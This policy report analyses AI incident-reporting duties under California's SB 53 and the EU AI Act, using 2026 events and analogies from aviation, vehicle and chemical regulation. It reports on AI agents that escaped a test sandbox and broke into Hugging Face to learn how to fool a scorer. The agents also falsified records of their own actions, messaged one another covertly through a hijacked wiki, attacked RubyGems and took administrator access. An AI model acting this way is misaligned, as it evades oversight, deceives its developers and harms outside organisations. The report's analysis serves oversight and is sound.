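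OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were always necessary at the High level. It promised to clarify the wording in later versions.

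This defence has a weak point, because whether the safeguards applied depended on long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI couldn't yet measure well. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and had relied on substitutes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among the subjects for which the company was still working out threats and tests.

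OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. It did not take the same precaution with autonomy, even though, according to the system card, US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Those tests don't prove that the model could have worked alone for days, but they give some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence.

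Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow plans they write themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity in the framework's wording.

California's attorney general could have settled the matter, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling appears to have become public since. If the office did investigate and found OpenAI's reading reasonable, other companies cannot learn from that finding.

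The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Johnston's view that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, which would invalidate OpenAI's February defence. Several experts thought the models had even reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston cautioned that the wording was again open to dispute, because the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws the models had used would qualify.

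When Nolan asked, OpenAI didn't say whether the models had reached the Critical level. In August it paused its largest planned training run of one kind, tightened its controls and started preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

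By then it was less clear which of OpenAI's promises were legally binding. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, as its framework under California law. This document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework in some areas. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might therefore be voluntary, although OpenAI could still be liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

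The February dispute produced useful evidence. Outsiders compared a published promise with a published account of a release, found an apparent mismatch and got OpenAI to explain what it had meant. But OpenAI can avoid a similar dispute by writing the condition about autonomy into its framework, which would make the promise clearer and easier to keep without making the model safer.

### Requiring particular tests

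A legislature could keep a disclosure duty from discouraging testing by specifying which tests companies must run. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make disclosure mandatory, because the duty could no longer discourage anyone from testing. But the real testing rules they cite have gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must check that a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

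A legally required list of AI tests would go out of date quickly. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced a simulated computer network for its models to attack, added scenarios to it three times and replaced part of its set of hacking puzzles. A law that named the tests in use in April 2025 would soon have required companies to run some that no longer revealed much. Companies might also train their models to do well on the official tests.

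Legislators could instead specify questions that companies must answer. Delaney and colleagues suggest that reports on internal use should cover whether a model, or an employee who might misuse it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. To assess a model's opportunity, for instance, a company would describe what systems the model can reach and who monitors it. Companies would still choose their own tests, but they would find it harder to ignore a subject. The EU already requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, so the disincentive to investigate should be weaker there.

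A company could still answer a required question badly. Models often perform better with more computing power, better tools or more skilful instructions, so a developer that tests a model without these can truthfully report a low score that understates what the model can do. A regulator needs enough expertise to notice this, and an office with two new posts may not have it.

### Bringing in outsiders

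Outside evaluators can catch weak testing if they have real access to the model. The UK institute's ten hours of work on GPT-5.3-Codex are a good reason to give them that access. Outside evaluators also have less reason than the developer to avoid bad news, since they don't sell the model.

Outside evaluators are often not fully independent. A company that invites them can choose whom to invite, what they see and how long they have. The Future of Life Institute therefore asks companies in its latest survey about each evaluator's financial ties and commercial dependence. There may also be too few qualified evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a late start for the audits since dropped from SB 53, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. In the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen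 its system for evaluating models.

Mandatory audits like those in Illinois make it harder for a company to shut outsiders out, but it can still promise very little testing.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees know which tests their company ran, what the results were and which tests it cancelled. SB 53's protections for staff who work on catastrophic risk therefore make it riskier for a company to hide a bad result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose has little effect unless the state has some chance of discovering what a firm knows.

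Whistleblowers are less useful when a company never investigated. A company that expects employees to reveal every bad result also has a stronger reason not to commission tests. But if the company promised a test in its framework and never ran it, an employee who knows this can report a violation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also exclude some useful witnesses. A programmer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of illegal conduct, but much of the dangerous conduct at an AI company is legal.

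A written whistleblowing policy does not guarantee that employees will use it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's written policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Companies, for their part, worry that an employee might reveal trade secrets or mistake an ordinary technical disagreement for a catastrophe. Reports to the attorney general carry less of that risk than leaks to the press.

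### Shielding those who report

A different remedy, used in American aviation, is to reduce the penalty for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

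The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA can still record a violation it discovers by other means, but it won't fine or suspend someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and people who committed another violation in the previous five years don't qualify.

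The system now receives tens of thousands of reports a year, many of them about near misses that no inspector would have seen. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. But a few similar reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly designed switch.

SB 53 has no equivalent to the aviation system's penalty waiver for people who report their own violations. Its exemption for good-faith statements doesn't protect a company whose incident report shows that it broke its own framework. A legislature could waive the penalty for companies that report promptly and fix the problem. It would have to exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation system does, or a company could knowingly ignore its framework and escape the penalty by reporting itself afterwards.

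Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of large frontier developers, and an official who reads about a model's unusual behaviour may be able to guess whose it is. Waiving a fine of at most $1 million also won't persuade a company to report something that could drive away customers or provoke lawsuits worth far more. Legislators could also bar the use of reports in private lawsuits, but injured people might then lose the best evidence they had.

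The aviation system mainly protects individuals, and that protection may transfer better to AI. An engineer at an AI company could report a near miss to a technical body with no power to impose fines, and the law could forbid the employer to punish the engineer for reporting it. The body could look for patterns across companies without publishing individual reports. Companies would object to employees sending confidential technical details to an outside organisation, and they would be right to demand that it protect its files as carefully as they protect their own.

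## Did incident reporting work when AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026?

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first serious test of the new reporting duties. The EU's AI Office received a report, but a California official said SB 53 didn't require one. Most of what the public knows came from Hugging Face, outside researchers and OpenAI's voluntary statements.

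### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, and on a more capable research prototype, which led the attack. OpenAI later said that the activity that led to the break-in began in May, and that the main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

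Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It announced the break-in on 16 July and told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on or who was operating it.

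On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later an internal monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack's peak to realise that its own agents were the attackers.

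OpenAI's disclosure was still valuable to the public because Hugging Face hadn't identified the source of the attack. OpenAI also let outside research groups METR and Redwood Research study about 1,300 agent transcripts. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two groups published a 91-page one. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

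In August, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents had broken in to get the answers. The agents had also altered records of their own actions, which could matter more under SB 53 than the break-in.

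### The four categories in SB 53

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the attack with the four categories of critical safety incident that the laws share. Arnold and Llerena concluded that three of the categories didn't apply and that it was doubtful whether the fourth did.

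Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The known damage was far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category fits the event best, but it also requires a death or an injury.

The fourth category, deception, doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

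In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't say whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports make the case for deception much stronger. A company could still argue that the agents were deceiving an automatic scorer and not the people or systems watching them, but that distinction is weak because the scorer was part of OpenAI's own test.

Journalists and lawyers have read the second part differently. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the law's exclusion applies to a test designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

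The third part is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking makes a model potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in capability, and this attack fell far short of mass injury. But SB 53 lists both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents had done both, and their developer didn't realise it for about a week. A careful company could reasonably have filed a report, but another might understandably have decided not to.

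California's emergency office took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, deputy director Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood published their findings on the altered records 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, but in this case the AI company's own models carried out the attack.

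### A circular duty

The fourth category requires a developer to know a lot about an incident before it has to report it. It may take a long investigation to learn whether an event involved deception and whether it shows increased catastrophic risk. But the state needs the report to decide whether an investigation is worthwhile. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should produce this information rather than depend on somebody already having it.

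A developer knows far more than the state does. OpenAI had the transcripts from the start, but the full reports didn't come until 26 August, 37 days after the first evidence on 20 July. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so if the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. A report filed then would probably have repeated the mistaken explanation about stolen answers. A developer that stopped investigating early could truthfully say it had no evidence of deception, and the state would have no report to question.

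New York's deadline will help a little from 2027 because it can start from a reasonable belief instead of a firm conclusion. But the company would still need to reasonably believe that the event met every part of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

Even a required report would have needed little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list further details that officials would want, such as how hard it was for the agents to escape the test environment, what instructions they had, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings.

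OpenAI answered some of these questions in its voluntary report, which included a timeline. It admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But Forlini notes that the report left out the specific prompt the agents received, which would help outsiders judge how likely the same thing is to happen elsewhere.

The outside review also had limits. Forlini says it covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says 26 June to 13 July, and neither period includes the activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which are the subjects a state investigator would want to start with.

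### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, doubts that this proves the European law works well. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators originally defined a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products built around a model. They reused that definition when they added rules for the models themselves after ChatGPT appeared.

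The attack fits that definition poorly. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody died, and there is no public sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only plausible category left is serious harm to property, but the Act appears to use "property" to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. Neither clearly covers attacks *by* a model as well as attacks *on* one. LawAI argues that both do, because the guidelines give the example of a model acting as the attacker by copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI also thinks this breach counts as serious because of the number of agents, their escape and their false records. Neither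 document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these duties, so companies have good reason to follow its interpretation.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The Act clearly applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale one day after the main attack began and two days before it peaked. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was probably enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a useful report then had to describe the prototype too, since the duty covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly.

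If OpenAI had been testing only the prototype, Hugging Face could have suffered the same break-in, but the duty to report it would have been much more doubtful. This is a poor boundary for the duty because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### The other incidents

Between May and June, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, and used it to pass messages to one another. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, which nobody noticed until late August. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

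The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date is crucial, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which duty applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. If OpenAI treated the event as a cybersecurity breach, the Code gave it five days to report, so a report filed in September would probably have been late.

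The attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, took longer to trace. The registry's security team noticed a flood of malicious packages on 12 May and suspended new accounts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, put the number of packages at about 2,000 and reported that some agents tried to steal access keys. Outside researchers connected the attack to OpenAI in September. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reported that OpenAI called the agents' tasks benign in its reply and began to investigate.

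The researchers also wrote that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems it was responsible. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Willison (2026) gives two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew about the attack and didn't contact RubyGems. A duty to report helps only with the second problem, while the first calls for better monitoring.

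In June OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' working systems without permission. Mission Local reports that California's SB 53 didn't cover those cases or the German wiki.

| Incident in 2026 | Who found it | Report to a regulator | Duty that might apply |
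|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI identified its own agents | AI Office: yes. California: not required, according to the state | EU: serious cybersecurity breach. California: deception, at most |
| German wiki, May to June | Outside researchers | AI Office: yes, on an undisclosed date | EU: unclear. California: none, according to Mission Local |
| RubyGems, May | RubyGems detected it; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI | AI Office: no | EU: perhaps a serious cybersecurity breach. California: deception, at most |
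| Australian health portal, June | LawAI's account doesn't name the finder | AI Office: OpenAI hasn't said | EU: perhaps a serious cybersecurity breach. California: deception, at most |
| Anthropic and Meta breakouts | The companies disclosed them; Mission Local doesn't say who noticed first | No public confirmation | EU: depends on the breach and on whether the model was on the market. California: none, according to Mission Local |

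OpenAI's name appears most often, but that doesn't prove it has the least control over its models. Researchers who know what traces one company's agents leave will find more of that company's incidents. OpenAI has also volunteered a lot of information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and started a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Silence from other developers could mean that they had no such incidents, that they missed them or that they kept them private.

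Arnold and Llerena warned in July that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to companies that cooperate than to those that don't. OpenAI's experience since then won't encourage its competitors to be open. A mandatory system would at least treat all companies alike.

### More than 80 losses of control

The California attorney general's office opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In his November complaint, Bonta states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

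The figure of 80 events is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the opening of the complaint doesn't include their dates or severity. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Still, in late July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be accurate, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's would have had a very incomplete picture.

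The lawsuit cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (see also Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). This supports Rinehart's argument that existing law can uncover dangers without new AI statutes. But the attorney general began investigating only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack, and the figure of 80 became public about four months after it. He might have asked for that figure in the spring if the state had been receiving reports.

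Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published how many incident reports it has received. The EU has received at least two, OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the German wiki. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027 and could well show no reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

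Worrying incidents did happen in 2026, so a total of zero would not show whether companies are ignoring the law or the definition excludes nearly everything that happened. Legislators would learn more if the emergency office also listed the publicly known incidents it considered and explained why each fell outside the definition.

### Reporting what a developer can observe

After the attack, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI's proposals for SB 53 also start with that definition. Under them, a developer would have to report certain events whether or not they caused harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and theft of an unreleased model's weights. A company can observe these events in its logs and could report them without first deciding whether they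 show an increase in catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, and so would the RubyGems attack once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. LawAI would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Otherwise a wider definition would give companies another reason not to look for incidents, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell found with product tests.

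LawAI wants frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers only incidents involving frontier models, and the public record doesn't confirm whether the prototype that led the attack was trained with enough computing power to count as one. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will be able to do what only the largest can do now.

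Near misses would also count, as would any other event that the developer believes is important for public safety, public health or national security. The emergency office could add categories by regulation, so legislators wouldn't have to predict every kind of incident.

The remaining proposals concern what happens after a first report. California lets companies amend their reports but can't use SB 53 to demand a follow-up. LawAI's proposals would let the emergency office require a developer to answer specific questions, compel records and testimony, and examine systems with outside experts. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. With these powers, an investigator could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, instead of relying on a review whose limits OpenAI had negotiated.

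LawAI would also replace the current summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk. A company could then no longer shorten its summary by assessing less. It would also have to tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level it last reported.

Wider sharing could make each report more useful. California officials can send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers with the same weakness. LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts to those developers and publication of anonymised findings. In the 1974 aviation case, United's warning to its own pilots never reached TWA's. AI companies are in a similar position because they run similar tests and may use the same software, so a report of one company's escape could warn the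 others.

LawAI mainly wants the European Commission to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and that near misses do too if they show a material increase in risk. It would also like the reporting duty to cover purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but it isn't sure the Act allows this. If it doesn't, the Commission could promise lenient treatment to companies that report everything. That would be easier than changing the law, but it would depend on companies' goodwill.

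### Too many reports

A reasonable objection to a wider definition is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted as circumventing the developer's controls, companies might have to report minor events every day, and officials could easily miss a dangerous one.

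The number of reports seems manageable if the definition of an incident covers only real losses of control. If five companies each had 80 a year (a guess, because nobody has published yearly figures), California's emergency office would receive 400 reports, or 200 for each of the two employees in its proposed budget. Two people could read that many short reports but investigate no more than a few.

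It is also reasonable to accept some false alarms in order to catch more real dangers. In the worked example, a narrow duty detected 20 percent of dangerous cases and never gave a false alarm. A duty that detects 80 percent is better as long as it gives false alarms in fewer than about 26 percent of safe cases. This limit assumes that the government adopts a burdensome strict rule after every alarm. In practice, an official can read an unimportant report and do nothing, so over-reporting mainly takes up staff time.

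Vagueness is a more serious problem. LawAI argues that its catch-all category wouldn't leave companies guessing, because it depends on what the developer believes is important. That protects companies from unfair penalties, but it also makes the duty hard to enforce. A developer that wants to stay silent can say it didn't consider the event important, and the state would need internal messages to show otherwise. The catch-all is useful for companies that want to cooperate, but the state has to rely on observable triggers to get reports from the rest.

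Those triggers need some limits. "Getting around controls" could describe an agent that breaks into a hospital's systems or one that finds another way to open a file after a program refuses. A regulator could set a minimum, such as an agent reaching the internet or another organisation's systems without permission, and revise it as it learns from companies' reports which events matter. New York's office has rulemaking power, but California's doesn't.

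Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting effort to the severity of the incident. Only the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and even then a company could send a brief notice first and a full report once it has the problem under control. For less severe incidents, companies could send periodic reports, with some of the information combined or anonymised. Officials would then learn of an attack on another company within days, while they could receive reports of dozens of contained escapes together every quarter. They could see whether the number of escapes was rising without opening a separate file for each one.

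## Did reporting lead to rules in other industries?

The staged approach to AI assumes that governments will learn from companies' reports and then act on them. American regulators have collected reports about automated cars, engineered particles, toxic chemicals and stolen personal data, and the oldest of these reporting requirements dates from 1986. The history of these requirements shows how often substantive rules followed, how long they took and whether the reports contributed much to them.

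A reporting duty can also reduce harm without any later rule. For example, a factory that has to publish how much it pollutes may decide to pollute less. The case for disclosure as a first stage doesn't depend on this effect, but the effect could make a reporting duty worthwhile even if legislators never pass stricter rules.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Congress had already given it the power to demand reports, so it needed no new law. The order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control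 speed while a human driver stays alert.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must also file monthly reports on many less serious crashes of automated driving systems. A company that fails to report can be fined $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. California's maximum penalty for an AI developer is $1 million per violation.

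The reporting duty has become less burdensome with experience. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 filing, estimates that 110 companies will submit about 9,600 reports a year. This would take about 19,200 hours, down from 31,300 in the previous estimate, and cost $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. NHTSA had found that duplicate reports added little information, and that a one-day deadline for the worst crashes forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although its own follow-up often began several days later. A 72-hour deadline for AI incidents could be similarly wasteful if nobody at the agency reads the reports when they arrive.

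The reports help NHTSA look for defects. Federal law already requires carmakers to recall vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, so a pattern of crashes can lead to an investigation and a recall without any new rule. Bommasani and colleagues hope that reports of AI incidents will sometimes work this way too, by showing existing regulators where to use their powers. But American law contains no general duty to recall a dangerous AI model.

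Companies don't always report honestly. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The agency had other evidence, including video from the car, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An AI regulator that receives only a short written description of an incident would have more trouble noticing such an omission.

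The data also have gaps. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the number of crashes can't show whose cars are safest. A carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed, so the count could fall without the roads becoming any safer.

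More than five years after the first order, NHTSA has not issued a safety standard for how automated vehicles drive. A planned rule is at the earliest stage, with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026, according to a regulatory agenda from the Office of Management and Budget. The US Department of Transportation promised the first standards for automated vehicles' competence in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Even if he succeeds, the standard could come more than seven years after the first crash reports.

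It isn't clear that the crash reports will have done much to shape the planned rule. The agenda's description of the rule mentions conflicting state laws and the lack of a uniform way to assess these vehicles, but not the crash data. Claims Journal links the new effort to robotaxis that drove through construction zones, failed to stop for school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything, its operator doesn't have to report it under the order, which covers only crashes. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many near misses.

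NHTSA is also loosening some older rules. For example, it has proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in cars designed to have no human driver. Regulators can therefore remove rules as well as add them in a second stage, and better evidence should help them do both.

### Nine years of asking about nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A chemical can behave differently at that size, which makes it useful in products such as paint and electronics but may also make it harmful in new ways. In January 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to voluntarily report what they knew about these materials. The agency presented the programme as a quicker way to gather the information it needed for "appropriate oversight" (EPA 2008).

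EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Most explained what the materials were and how they used them, but very few sent studies of whether the materials were toxic or where they ended up in the environment. EPA had also asked companies to help produce new test data, and four agreed.

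EPA compared the submissions with two outside databases to see what was missing. It found 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The programme had received information on 28 of them, and for 13 of those the submissions covered only research materials. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), a press release from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, counted individual materials instead of chemicals and put the coverage at less than 10 percent.

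EPA judged that the programme "can be considered successful", but admitted that many gaps in the safety data remained and said it was considering mandatory powers. In May 2010 Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010) that EPA was planning new rules for later that year. They warned that products might meanwhile be reaching the market before EPA had reviewed all the available information about their risks.

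EPA issued a mandatory reporting rule in January 2017, nine years after it launched the voluntary programme. EPA (2017) required companies to report once on each material, including how much they made, how people might be exposed and what they knew about its health effects. But EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2020 filing, confirms that companies did not have to develop additional data. A company could therefore comply without ever testing a material for toxicity. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk have the same weakness.

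EPA restricted some nanomaterials through a separate system. American law requires EPA to review chemicals it considers new before companies manufacture them, and EPA can demand tests or limit exposure. Since 2005, three years before the voluntary programme began, EPA had identified more than 200 nanomaterials among the chemicals submitted for this review. Neither the voluntary nor the mandatory reports appear to have led to a general safety standard for nanomaterials.

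### Toxic releases and the Clean Air Act

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires many American factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The law set no limit on releases, but EPA publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. EPA had set air standards for only seven hazardous pollutants in nearly 20 years. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to list 189 hazardous pollutants and ordered EPA to set standards for the industries that emit them.

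This is the best example here of reports informing a strict rule. Supporters of the amendments used the inventory's figures to show how much pollution the old law had missed, and Congress passed them within two years of the figures' publication. But legislators had been arguing about air pollution, especially acid rain, for most of the 1980s, and President George H. W. Bush wanted a new law. The inventory gave legislators better evidence for a bill they were already debating. EPA then took several more years to write the standards, and issued its first major one for chemical plants in 1994.

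### Breach notices and security rules

The first US data-breach notification law took effect in California in July 2003. It requires organisations to tell people when somebody has stolen certain personal data about them. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as customers had obtained their records. After an outcry, it also notified more than 100,000 people in other states, most of which had no such law. Other states soon copied California, and all 50 had one by 2018.

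Some states also began requiring businesses to protect the data they hold. California's requirement to take reasonable precautions took effect in 2005, but its legislators had passed it before ChoicePoint sent its notices. Disclosure seems to have mattered more in Massachusetts, where legislators passed a data-security law in 2007, a few months after the retailer TJX disclosed that hackers had stolen tens of millions of card numbers. Detailed regulations took effect there in 2010. New York didn't add a general security requirement until 2019, and Congress still hasn't passed one that covers businesses in general.

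| | What companies had to report | What regulators learned | Substantive rule | Role of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | Crashes, from 2021 | Possible defects, but not crash rates | None yet on how the vehicles drive; planned by January 2029 | Support investigations; little visible influence on the planned rule |
| Nanomaterials | Existing information, voluntarily from 2008 and by law from 2017 | Which materials companies made, but little about toxicity | No general standard | Gaps in the voluntary reports helped justify mandatory ones |
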